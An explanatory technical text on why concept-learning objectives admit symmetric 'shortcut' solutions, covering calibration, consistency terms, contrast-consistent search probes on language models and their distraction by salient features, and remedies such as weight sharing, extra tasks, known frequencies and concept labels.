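They compared the methods on images of the digits 0 to 5, where the label shows only whether the digit is 0, in {1, 2}, or in {3, 4, 5}. A single ordinary model had a calibration error of 0.588 on the digits the label does not identify. Their version of BEARS, with five members, reduced it to 0.102. Training toward the even division gave 0.054, and averaging over the symmetries gave 0.013. A diffusion model, which fills in the concepts in several steps and can represent links between them, reached 0.021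 after ten times as many passes through the data as the single model. When they pushed the ensemble members harder to disagree, the ensemble's answer accuracy fell from 99.7% to 67.8%.

The comparison favours the methods that receive more information. The researchers gave their own method the correct symmetry group and the training target the exact set of digits for each label, while the ensemble and the diffusion model had to learn the ambiguity from the training answers. All the tasks were also small, with groups that a computer can easily list in full.

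### What calibrated doubt cannot do

A model can have a low calibration error without having learned anything. When Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf trained an independent model on exclusive-or with the even division as its target, it gave every bit a probability of one half. Its calibration error was 0.016, close to the 0.013 for the average over symmetries, but it got 50.1% of the answers right, while the average got 97.0%.

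A wrong symmetry group can also produce a good calibration score. In the task with six digits, enlarging the group so that it also mixed the digit 0 with 1 and 2 reduced the calibration error on the ambiguous digits to 0.009, which is better than with the correct group, but lowered answer accuracy from 99.6% to 83.5%. A designer can detect this mistake from the answers, but a group that is too small is harder to notice. When the group covered only the swap of 1 and 2, answer accuracy did not change, while the calibration error was 0.379 because the model remained overconfident about 3, 4 and 5. Measuring that error requires concept labels, which the designer does not have.

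Even perfect calibration does not show which reading is correct. The ambulance in the earlier example may cross a red light if no pedestrian is present. Suppose its extractor divides its belief evenly among the three scenes that require an ordinary car to stop. A pedestrian is present in two of them, so the ambulance assigns a probability of 2/3 to a pedestrian whenever there is a pedestrian, a red light or both. It now stops for every pedestrian, which it did not do with the swapped extractor, but it also stops at every red light, so it can never use the exception in its new rule.

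## Consistency terms, and truth confused with other features

A designer may know how two inputs are related without knowing what either one shows. For example, a rotated image of a digit shows the same digit as the original, and a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. A consistency term penalises a model when its predictions for two related inputs violate the relation. It needs no concept labels, because the relation holds whatever the inputs show.

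An agreement term requires the same prediction for two versions of one input, while a relational term requires predictions for different inputs to obey a logical relation. Work on language models uses both. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) studies methods that detect gaps in a model's knowledge, and defines a method as consistent if it gives the same result for a question and for a copy with a minor typo. The label-free training in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) requires opposite ratings for an assertion and its contrary, and the same rating for all lines of reasoning that reach the same answer.

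### Two versions of one input

Let x and x′ be two versions of an input. A typical agreement penalty is

Σ [ p(c|x) − p(c|x′) ]², summed over every concept list c.

The swapped model replaces the two probabilities with p(σ⁻¹(c)|x) and p(σ⁻¹(c)|x′). As with reconstruction, substituting c = σ(c′) only reorders the original sum, so the penalty is the same for every one-to-one map σ, whether or not σ is a symmetry of the rules. The same holds for any measure that compares the two probabilities of each list and sums the results without using the names of the concepts.

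A consistency penalty that treats digit labels as numbers can change when the labels are shifted. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the digits a network reads in an image and in its rotated copy. A network that reads 4 and 5 gets a penalty of 1, while a network whose readings are shifted by five, wrapping around after 9, reads 9 and 0 and gets a penalty of 9. If each network reads both versions alike, both penalties are zero, so the best scores still tie.

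Agreement terms do not penalise mergers either, because an extractor that gives every image the same output has perfect agreement. They do penalise extractors whose concepts depend on handwriting or wording, but neither the swapped nor the merged extractor has this fault.

### Inputs linked by a relation

Now let R be the relation that the concepts of x and x′ should satisfy. One way to penalise violations is to add up their probabilities:

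Σ p(c|x) · p(c′|x′), summed over every pair (c, c′) that violates R.

Applying σ to the model moves the probability of each pair (c, c′) to the pair (σ(c), σ(c′)). The sum stays the same if σ preserves R, meaning that (σ(c), σ(c′)) satisfies R exactly when (c, c′) does.

For a shared network trained on addition modulo ten, the symmetry adds five to every digit, modulo ten. It preserves the relation "the second digit is one more than the first, modulo ten", so a term based on this relation does not break the tie. It does not preserve "the second digit is larger", because 2 and 7 become 7 and 2. A designer who knows which of two images shows the larger digit can therefore break the tie, but that knowledge is partial information about the concepts.

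Negation is the simplest relation. A statement's truth value c is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and its negation has the value c′ = 1 − c. The only one-to-one map on these two values, apart from the identity, exchanges them. This exchange preserves the relation, because if c′ = 1 − c, then 1 − c′ = 1 − (1 − c). Negation consistency is the exclusive-or rule with the answer always 1, and two-bit exclusive-or still allows the exchange even when one network reads both inputs.

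### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known use of negation consistency is a method for finding what a language model represents as true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) started from the worry that a model trained on human text or ratings may output errors that people make or fail to notice. They looked for truth in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it reads a text, without using concept labels or output labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps.

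1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts form a contrast pair, x⁺ and x⁻.
2. Run the language model on both and record the activations at the last token, the final unit of text that the model reads.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
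4. Train a probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a number p between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true.

The probe learns by minimising two terms, averaged over the questions. With p⁺ and p⁻ for its ratings of the two texts, they are

consistency: (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²,

confidence: min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two ratings add up to one. A probe could make it zero by rating everything 0.5, so the second term penalises a pair in which neither text gets a rating near zero. To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and chooses "Yes" if the average exceeds 0.5.

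CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten data sets and five language models. The models' own more probable answers, adjusted for any bias towards one answer, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. These averages exclude a sixth model that had trained on nine of the ten data sets, including some of the test examples. For one model, a prefix of absurd questions and answers lowered the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers took this as early evidence that the probe could find knowledge that the outputs did not show. But a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so the absurd prefix may just have been confusing.

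### Exchanging true and false

The exchange replaces every rating p by 1 − p. Reversing the sign of all a linear probe's weights does this, so the result is always another linear probe. The consistency term becomes (1 − p⁺ + 1 − p⁻ − 1)² = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)², which equals the original (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)².

The published confidence term is not quite invariant. Suppose a probe rates "Yes" at 0.9 and "No" at 0.2.

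| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence, as published | Total, as published | Total, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Exchanged | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When both ratings are flipped from p to 1 − p, the published loss falls from 0.05 to 0.02. The difference between the two versions is (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)(1 − |p⁺ − p⁻|), here 0.1 × 0.3. Its sign depends only on whether the two ratings add up to more or less than one, so the loss is lower for whichever version has the lower total rating, and the drop doesn't distinguish true from false. The difference is zero when the ratings add up to exactly one, as they do for a perfect probe.

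Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, treat the asymmetry as an accident of the formula that pulls ratings downwards for no good reason. A probe that gives every text the same rating has the lowest loss when that rating is 0.4. Their corrected term is the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which makes the loss exactly invariant. The original version has remained in use, for example in the description of CCS in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025).

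Burns and colleagues knew that their loss does not determine which side is "Yes". In their evaluation, they scored each probe both ways on the test set and kept the higher accuracy. This step uses labels, but takes only one bit of information from them.

### A separate flip for every question

The loss has far more symmetries than swapping true and false, because it is a sum of terms that each depend on only one question. If that swap were the only symmetry, one labelled question would be enough to use the probe.

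The first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues takes any yes-or-no feature h of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of words. Let a probe rate the "Yes" text at h and the "No" text at 1 − h. The ratings add up to one, so the consistency term is zero, and one of them is zero, so the confidence term is too. The probe has the best possible loss, and its answer to every question is simply h. (A real probe can only approach ratings of exactly 0 and 1.)

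The second theorem covers imperfect probes. Take any probe p and any classifier that assigns "Yes" or "No" to each question. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the classifier's, replace both ratings in that pair by one minus their value. For the pair rated 0.9 and 0.2, this changes the average that decides the answer from 0.85 to 0.15, so "Yes" becomes "No", while the corrected loss stays at 0.02. The new probe has the same loss as the old one and gives all the classifier's answers. (The proof overlooks one case: if the average is exactly 0.5, it stays there and the answer does not change.)

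For N questions, there are 2ᴺ ways to choose which answers to flip, and these flips form a group of symmetries. Applying them to the true answers produces every possible list of answers. By the general argument, an objective that is unchanged by all these flips gives the true list the same loss as every other list. With ten questions, all 1,024 lists have the same loss.

The argument also requires a model class that contains the flipped probes, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not show that a real probe can express them. A linear probe cannot flip its answers to any chosen set of questions when there are many questions and few activation dimensions, but it nearly can when there are few questions. Suppose the activations have at least 2N − 2 dimensions and the only linear dependencies among the activations of the 2N texts come from subtracting the averages. Then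 for any list of answers except "always Yes" and "always No", which the subtraction rules out, some linear probe gives those answers with a loss arbitrarily close to zero. For 600 questions in a single wording, about 1,200 dimensions are enough. Such a probe need not follow any sensible pattern on new questions, so in practice the probes that matter are those that track some feature the language model already represents.

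### Banana, Shed and Alice

Which feature a trained probe tracks therefore has to be tested. Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on the language models Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion), and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They also applied two methods without a consistency term to the difference between the two activations in each pair: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means clustering. They trained each method from 50 random seeds.

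In the first experiment, the task was to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers appended the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods had done well on the original prompts, but with the extra words their accuracy at classifying sentiment fell to chance (50%). PCA and k-means instead separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts. The CCS probes split into two groups, and a substantial number of seeds predicted the extra word with 100% accuracy. Probes trained with labels still worked, so the activations did contain the sentiment of the review.

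Such words would not appear in a real data set, so the second experiment used an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with, and randomly added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately, but not the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5. The instruction-trained T5 was more robust, so the researchers repeated her opinion five times to get a similar result.

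In a third experiment, Alice never stated a view on the text in question. In the prompt's examples, she classified texts by topic and always got company texts wrong because she disliked capitalism. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for company texts and the right answer for other topics. PCA and k-means mostly kept giving the right answer. The instruction-trained T5 showed no such effect.

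These results do not show that the probes detect a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the second experiment may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. This does not affect the conclusion about what the loss can identify, because neither feature is the sentiment of the review.

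### How a word that both texts share can pass the test

"Banana" appears in both texts of a pair, so a probe that only detected the word would rate both alike and violate negation consistency. A consistent probe must instead rate "positive" as true in Banana prompts and "negative" as true in Shed prompts, or the reverse. This rule is the exclusive-or of the added word and the last word of the prompt.

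*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how such a combination can reach the probe. If the language model represents combinations of features in their own directions, as some earlier work suggests, the difference between the two endings varies slightly between Banana prompts and Shed prompts. CCS subtracts one average for all prompts, which removes what the two groups have in common but leaves half of the gap between them, with a plus sign in one group and a minus sign in the other. This remainder satisfies the consistency and confidence terms as well as truth does.

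Their remedy, cluster normalisation, subtracts a separate average for each group. To find the groups without labels, the method averages the two activations in each pair and clusters the averages. Each pair contains one true and one false text, so the average should carry little information about truth, and the clusters should reflect other features. The table shows average accuracy against the correct answers on Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model.

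| Method | Random words, one average | Random words, by cluster | Alice, one average | Alice, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Probes trained with labels reached 0.94 with the random words and 0.85 with Alice. Cluster normalisation recovered much of the loss for CCS but hardly helped PCA in the Alice experiment. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinion distracted probes less than in the original experiments. Only a few CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed her opinion, though it often distracted probes on other models. The team could not reproduce the third experiment on any of the three models they tried.

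Cluster normalisation changes the activations so that the distracting feature is harder to find, but it does not add a preference for truth to the loss, which is still unchanged when true and false are swapped. It can also remove truth by mistake. If the right answer is "positive" for every review in a cluster, the last word and the truth always coincide there, and subtracting the cluster's averages removes both.

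### Why prominent features win

A feature is salient if the activations vary strongly along it. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) traced probes' tendency to pick up such features to the confidence term. They trained probes on the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, using both terms or only one. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over 30 seeds on the five data sets where CCS works well.

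| Data set | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities and countries | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDb reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The consistency term, which was supposed to encode the logic of truth, does little by itself. If the activations hardly vary along some direction, a probe that reads this direction rates everything near 0.5, so its ratings for the two halves of a contrast pair add up to about one, which satisfies the term. The confidence term penalises such probes and therefore favours directions with high variance. Truth is often one of these directions, because the researcher built the contrast pairs to differ in it. The experiments on Chinchilla and T5 also suggest that the consistency term does little. CCS and PCA gave the same answers more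 often than independent methods of equal accuracy would, although PCA has no consistency term.

The two texts in a pair may also differ in features other than truth. CCS averaged only 59% on COPA, a data set that asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. Schouten and Bloem replaced the CCS loss with a calculation that ranks all directions by how strongly the two texts in a pair oppose each other along them. The top direction in COPA was sentiment. For example, it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious" for the premise "The host served dinner to his guests". The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. The calculation can show a designer that there are two candidates, but the researchers had to look at examples to see that the first was sentiment, and use correct answers to see that the second was truth.

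The problem persists on newer models and with more methods. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, added distracting features to maths problems given to Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than five points in most cases, and a different grammatical tense by less than two. The researchers suggest that agreement is the most salient of the three features to the model.

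They also used politicians' statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt was about political leaning, all methods predicted it well. When it was about correctness, all methods except a combination of many PCA probes still predicted political leaning better than correctness. They tried cluster normalisation on only some of their tests and reported that it did not change their conclusions. The opposite failure also occurs. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), internal coherence maximisation, which searches for labels that are consistent and predict one another, did no better than chance when the intended concept, an arbitrary taste in poems, was not salient.

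### What "and" adds

Burns and colleagues suggested a stronger constraint than negation for telling the true side of the probe from the false side. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, so that one is true and the other false, then "both are true" is false and "at least one is true" is true. The side where the probe puts "at least one is true" is therefore the true side.

A consistency term for "and" penalises a probe with true and false exchanged, because the exchange turns "and" into "or". If a and b are the truth values of statements A and B, then "A and B" has the value ab. The exchanged values are a′ = 1 − a and b′ = 1 − b, and the exchanged value of "A and B" is 1 − ab = 1 − (1 − a′)(1 − b′), which is the value of "A or B" for a′ and b′.

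| Statement | True values | Exchanged values | Coherent falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | true | false | false |
| Cats lay eggs | false | true | true |
| Cats are mammals and lay eggs | false | true | false |
| Cats are mammals or lay eggs | true | false | true |

The exchanged values violate the rules for both "and" and "or". The last column contains the same two mistakes about cats, but its values for the compound statements follow correctly from them, so it satisfies every logical relation in the table.

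In general, if the relations cover only "not", "and" and "or" and there are n basic statements, each of the 2ⁿ ways to assign truth values to them extends to the compounds without contradiction. Adding compounds therefore removes the exchange but leaves as many coherent lists as there were before. These lists are not relabelled copies of one another. For two statements and their conjunction, the coherent lists are 000, 010, 100 and 111. A probe that rates each statement separately can be relabelled only by flipping the ratings of some statements, and every choice of flips turns at least one of the four lists into an incoherent one. By Xu's test, the four lists do not form an affine coset. (A map on whole lists could exchange two of them and leave the rest alone, but a fixed flip for each statement cannot.)

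The coherent falsehood therefore scores as well as the truth, although it does not come from a relabelling symmetry. As in MNIST-EvenOdd, only the best scores tie, but that is enough that optimizing the objective can fail to find the truth.

A term that relates several answers behaves similarly. If it requires exactly one of three proposed answers to be correct, it rules out swapping correct and incorrect, because the swap would make two answers correct. But it doesn't determine which of the three is correct.

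The proposal also assumes that the language model represents the truth of compound statements. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), this requires the model to judge both parts, interpret the "and" or "or" between them, and work out the joint truth value. The model does not have to do this reliably, because the exchange leaves open only a single bit, which side is true. If the model's errors are not systematic, a slight advantage over chance on many compounds would be enough to determine that bit.

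Relations that link the basic statements, such as "if cats are mammals, they are animals", rule out more of the 2ⁿ lists. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding such relations will ever single out the model's own knowledge. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs also satisfy the consistency properties of knowledge. Burns had argued that there would be few enough of these truth-like features to enumerate and check. Farquhar and colleagues dispute this too, because language models can represent a great many features.

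The disagreement depends partly on how coherent the simulated beliefs are. Real people contradict themselves, so a large enough set of consistency relations should penalize many simulated believers. But a model's own knowledge probably contains contradictions too, and a fictional expert who is wrong about one subject and careful about everything else could satisfy more of the relations than the model does.

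## What does break the tie

A swapped model ties with the intended one only if the swap preserves the rules, the model class contains the swapped model, and every term of the objective gives both models the same score. For the model to learn the intended concepts, a designer must make one of these conditions fail. The designer can add rules that the swap does not preserve, choose an architecture that cannot represent the swapped model, or supply information about the concepts that makes the two scores differ.

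How much this achieves depends on the symmetry, as the exclusive-or of two bits shows. Besides the identity, its symmetries are the double flip, the exchange of positions, and the two combined. The table lists what happens to each when a designer adds something to the answers. (It leaves out the twelve mergers, which a reconstruction term can remove.)

| Added to the answers | Flip both bits | Exchange positions | Flip and exchange |
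|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each bit | still ties | removed | removed |
| One shared network for both bits | still ties | removed | removed |
| A second rule, "both bits are 1" | removed | still ties | removed |
| Known shares of ones: 30% and 60% | removed | removed | removed |
| Known shares of ones: 30% and 70% | removed | removed | still ties |
| A concept label for one pair, 01 | removed | removed | still ties |
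| Concept labels for two pairs, 01 and 00 | removed | removed | removed |

### Separate networks and shared ones

Take the exclusive-or of three bits, with a separate network for each bit. The networks fit the answers if α₁(a) ⊕ α₂(b) ⊕ α₃(c) = a ⊕ b ⊕ c for all a, b and c. If only a changes, the right side flips, so α₁(a) must flip too, and α₁(a) ⊕ a is a constant k₁. The same holds for the other two networks, so each network either always reads its bit correctly (k = 0) or always flips it (k = 1). The rule then requires k₁ ⊕ k₂ ⊕ k₃ = 0, so either no network flips its bit or exactly two do. That leaves four maps, compared with the 65,536 that fit the answers when one unrestricted network reads all three bits.

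If one network reads all three bits, the three constants are equal, so k ⊕ k ⊕ k, which equals k, must be 0, and only the identity remains. With two bits, k ⊕ k is 0 for either value of k, so sharing the network does not rule out flipping both bits.

Addition modulo ten follows the same pattern. A shared network can shift every digit by k if the shifts in each sum total a multiple of ten. With two digits, 2k must be a multiple of ten, so k can be 0 or 5. With three digits, 3k must be a multiple of ten, so k can only be 0. In general, the number of possible shifts is the greatest common divisor of ten and the number of digits. The table counts the maps that fit all the answers when training covers every combination.

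| Concepts per example | Exclusive-or, separate networks | Exclusive-or, shared network | Modulo ten, separate networks | Modulo ten, shared network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 | 1 | 10,000 | 5 |

Adding a third digit to each sum breaks the tie without any concept labels, but adding a fifth makes the tie worse than it was with two digits. With separate networks, every extra concept multiplies the number of solutions.

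In the main experiment on this remedy, Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts in 100% of their models for the exclusive-or of three bits, and in 0% once they had made the models "disentangled". They define a disentangled model as having one map per concept, so that each learned concept depends only on its own true concept. This definition alone does not explain the 0%, because it allows a separate network for each concept as well as a shared one. Separate networks leave four readings, three of them shortcuts. If each network's starting weights are drawn symmetrically around zero, a run that fits the answers is equally likely to end at any of the four, so about three in four such runs should have learned a shortcut.

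The argument for this task in the paper's appendix resolves the puzzle. It uses a single map α for all three bits and needs only two examples. The first, α(0) ⊕ α(0) ⊕ α(0) = 0, forces α(0) = 0, and the second, α(0) ⊕ α(0) ⊕ α(1) = 1, forces α(1) = 1. The network was a linear layer with one weight and one bias. The drop from 100% to 0% therefore seems to measure the effect of sharing weights across an odd number of bits, with no perception involved. On two bits, the same layer would probably have learned to flip both bits in about half of the runs. The percentages cover only models that fitted the answers well, so they don't show how often training failed to fit.

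Weight sharing needs no labels, but it does not help enough when the training data are incomplete. On MNIST-EvenOdd, a shared network still has 36 readings that fit. Weight sharing also requires an input already divided into parts of the same kind.

Splitting a street scene into objects can bring in labels through the detector's training data. For the dashcam data in BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues ran each frame through an object detector trained on MS-COCO, a large collection of photographs in which people had marked persons, cars, traffic lights and other objects. A single network then predicted all 21 concepts from the detector's features. Because it received all the features at once, it could still swap or merge concepts.

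### A second set of rules

A designer can also train one extractor on several tasks that use the same concepts. Marconato and colleagues prove that this has the same effect as joining the rules with "and", since a map is optimal only if it preserves the answers of every task. A symmetry therefore remains only if every task's rules share it.

Their test, MNIST-AddMul, uses three digit pairs: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. A shared network trained on the sums 1, 2 and 4 has two solutions. It can read the digits correctly, or it can read 0, 1, 2, 3 as 1, 0, 1, 4. A network trained on the products 0, 0 and 3 must read 0 correctly, but it can swap 1 and 3 and read 2 as anything, since 2 occurs only in a product with 0. The paper counts eight solutions for the products, which allows four readings of 2. Allowing all ten digits gives twenty. Only the correct reading satisfies both tasks, because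 the wrong reading that fits the sums turns 0 × 2 = 0 into 1 × 1 = 1.

The results from the trained models mostly match this count. All three methods had a concept score of about zero with sums alone and above 98 with both tasks. With products alone, the score ranged from 37.6 for DeepProbLog to 78.1 for Logic Tensor Networks, and neither Logic Tensor Networks nor the semantic loss ever classified a 2 correctly.

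An extra task helps only if the tied readings give different answers on it. Suppose a shared network learns digits from the last digit of their sum, which still allows every digit to be shifted by five. Adding the last digit of the difference as a task doesn't help, because shifting both digits by five leaves their difference unchanged. The last digit of the product does break the tie. The shifted digits give (a + 5)(b + 5) = ab + 5(a + b) + 25, which has the same last digit as ab only when a + b is odd. Each of the 50 pairs with an even sum therefore contradicts the shift. For example, 2 × 2 ends in 4, but the shifted digits give 7 × 7 = 49, which ends in 9.

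A second task also helps with the driving rule, but it doesn't remove every shortcut. If the training data contain the correct decisions for both the car and the ambulance, "red light only" is the only scene where the car stops and the ambulance goes. The extractor has to identify that scene, so it can no longer swap pedestrians and red lights. But a lone pedestrian and a pedestrian at a red light still lead to the same two decisions, so 4 of the 27 maps remain, and 3 of them are shortcuts. To remove those, the designer would need a task in which a red light matters even when a pedestrian is present.

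This remedy requires finding such tasks and collecting answers for them, which Marconato and colleagues note may be impractical. They also note that tightening the original rules instead requires an expert and may exclude the intended concepts.

### Known concept frequencies

The third premise fails if a term changes its value when someone applies the swap. The cheapest such term uses a single number. Suppose a designer of the two-bit task knows that the first bit is 1 in 30% of cases. The objective can then include a penalty for the gap between this share, q, and the share p that the extractor reports over the whole training set. A common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

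D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The correct reading gives 30%, so its penalty is zero. The flipped reading gives 70%, so its penalty is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.7) = 0.4 × ln(7/3), or 0.339 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). The rest of the objective is equal for the two readings, so any positive weight on this penalty makes the correct one optimal.

The designer's estimate of the share only has to be on the same side of one half as the true share. If the true share is t and the designer assumes q, the flipped reading's penalty exceeds the correct one's by (1 − 2t) ln((1 − q)/q). With a true share of 30%, assuming 45% favours the correct reading by 0.080 nats, and assuming 55% favours the flipped reading by the same amount. The closer the true share is to one half, the easier it is to get the side wrong and the smaller the difference between the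 penalties. At exactly one half, the penalty cannot separate the readings, whatever the designer assumes.

Unlike the even-use term, a term with the right target also penalises many irregular maps. The even-use term favoured the shortcut that exchanges 000 with 011. This shortcut raises the share of ones in the second and third bits from 30% to 58%, so a term with a 30% target penalises each of those bits by 0.168 nats.

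Other irregular maps incur no penalty. The lists 011 and 101 both lead to the answer 0 and both have a probability of 0.063, so swapping them changes no frequencies. Even knowing how often every combination occurs does not reveal a symmetry that maps each list to an equally common one. For the same reason, the term cannot detect the shift by five if all ten digits are equally common.

A concept's frequency is information about the concept, since somebody has to recognise red lights to count them. It is not a concept label, because it describes no particular image. The designer may be able to take the frequency from another source, such as traffic statistics, but it then has to match the frequency in the training images.

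Marconato and colleagues' counts for BDD-OIA show how informative such a number could be. They list 5,381 frames with a red light and 163 with a person, so an extractor that swapped the two would report about 33 times as many frames with a person as there are. These counts were available because people had annotated the frames.

Marconato and colleagues did not test a term of this kind. The closest one they tested is the even-use term, so how well training with known frequencies works still needs to be tested.

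### How many concept labels are enough

Concept labels also defeat the third premise, and most directly. Marconato and colleagues give formulas for how many deterministic maps remain when an unrestricted network has labels for some of the concept lists. If n lists lead to an answer and ν of them are labelled, the labels fix the outputs for those ν lists, so the answer contributes a factor of n^(n − ν) to the count. With perfect reconstruction as well, the factor is (n − ν)!, because no two lists may share an output.

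For the exclusive-or of three bits, each answer has four lists:

| Labelled lists per answer | Maps that fit the answers and labels | With perfect reconstruction as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 36 |
| 2 | 256 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

An unrestricted network needs labels for all eight combinations, or for six if it also reconstructs the input perfectly. With a separate network per bit, labels for two of the bits are enough, since the rule then determines whether the third network flips its bit. A single network shared across the bits needs no labels. Architectural restrictions can therefore replace labels, and a designer who cannot split the input will need more labels.

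These counts assume the extractor treats all images of one combination alike, so one label is valid for all of them. Real networks need many labelled images per combination.

Takemura and colleagues ask how few labels are enough if the designer chooses them well. They start from a set of rules that leaves k shortcuts, so k + 1 one-to-one maps are still possible. A query names one output of the network, and a person answers with the concept it should stand for. If there are r concept names, each reply has at most r possible values, so m replies can distinguish at most rᵐ maps. The designer therefore needs at least log_r(k + 1) queries, rounded up. Asking about every output on which the remaining maps disagree is always enough, and there are at most r such outputs.

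Their example with four outputs, whose rules pair 0 with 3 and 1 with 2, leaves eight one-to-one maps. The lower bound is log₄ 8 = 1.5, so at least two queries are needed, and two are enough. The first asks for the output for the digit 0, and the reply, 0, leaves only (0, 1, 2, 3) and (0, 2, 1, 3). The second asks for the output for the digit 1, which decides between them. Asking about the digit 3 second would waste a query, because the rule already fixes its output once the output for 0 is known.

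In their successor example, the three valid maps are rotations of each other, and a single label picks one out.

Takemura and colleagues attribute the difference to how the rules connect the outputs. In the rotation example, the rules link all three outputs, so fixing one determines the other two. In the four-output example, the rules link the outputs in two unconnected pairs, so each pair needs its own label.

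A label rules out exactly the symmetries that change the labelled concept. Every rotation except the identity changes all three names, so any one label is enough to rule out those rotations. In the four-output example, swapping 1 and 2 leaves 0 unchanged, so a label for 0 does not rule out the swap.

To rule out an exchange of the pedestrian and red-light concepts in the driving rule, the designer therefore needs a labelled frame that contains exactly one of the two. A frame with both or neither has the same labels under either reading.

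Takemura and colleagues propose choosing queries by listing the maps that still fit and asking about the output with the most different readings. This needs at most as many labels as there are shortcuts or disputed outputs, whichever is smaller. They also offer a rough formula, based on k log₂ k, for the number of labels needed when labels are chosen at random. For the four-output example, it gives about 20, which is far too high. Random labels succeed as soon as they include one from each pair of digits, which takes three draws on average.

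Each of these numbers is the number of labels that makes the intended map the only optimum. Training may still not reach that optimum, as happened with the labels for 4 and 9 on MNIST-EvenOdd.

### Checking a task before training

In principle, a designer can find out in advance whether rules and data leave a tie. Takemura and colleagues prove that ruling out a shortcut is coNP-complete by building a set of rules from a logical formula. Each variable in the formula gets two outputs and two names, "true" and "false", so that every one-to-one map represents an assignment of truth values. The rules always accept the intended map, and they accept any other map only if its assignment makes the formula true. A shortcut therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A method that could quickly rule out shortcuts in every case could also quickly recognise formulas without solutions, and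 none is known.

In the same construction, each shortcut corresponds to exactly one solution of the formula. Counting shortcuts is therefore as hard as counting solutions, which is #P-complete. Finding the smallest set of labels that removes all shortcuts is NP-hard when the designer has to choose from a fixed list of labels, each of which may cover several outputs.

The problem remains hard even when it is restricted to relabellings. Xu studies rules over yes-or-no concepts, written as compact circuits. Deciding whether flipping one given concept always leaves the answer unchanged is coNP-complete, even if the designer knows that every other concept matters. Deciding whether some combination of flips preserves the rule is also coNP-complete when turning a concept on can only push the answer in one direction, as in the driving rule. For rules in general, Xu proves a slightly weaker hardness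 result, which relies on a randomised construction.

These are worst-case results, and small tasks are often easy. The program by Takemura and colleagues uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which the user states conditions and a solver finds everything that meets them. The designer lists the outputs, concept names and rules, excludes the intended map, and runs the solver to look for another. If it finds none, the task is free of shortcuts. Across eight benchmark tasks, searches capped at 10,000 maps took about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

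Bortolotti and colleagues' benchmark suite, rsbench, includes a similar tool called countrss, which uses automated reasoning to check for shortcuts and count them before training. According to Takemura and colleagues, it must generate every possible list of true concepts, which is 3,125 lists for MNIST-Half but about 387 million for Kandinsky, with its 18 concepts of three values each. Their own program avoids this by working from the rules and a few examples.

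That saving makes its results for the harder tasks one-sided. For BDD-OIA, Takemura and colleagues used eight hand-made examples and reached the limit of 10,000 maps. More examples can only remove maps, so finding no shortcut with eight would have proved that the full data set has none, but finding at least 10,000 does not show how many would remain with the full data set.

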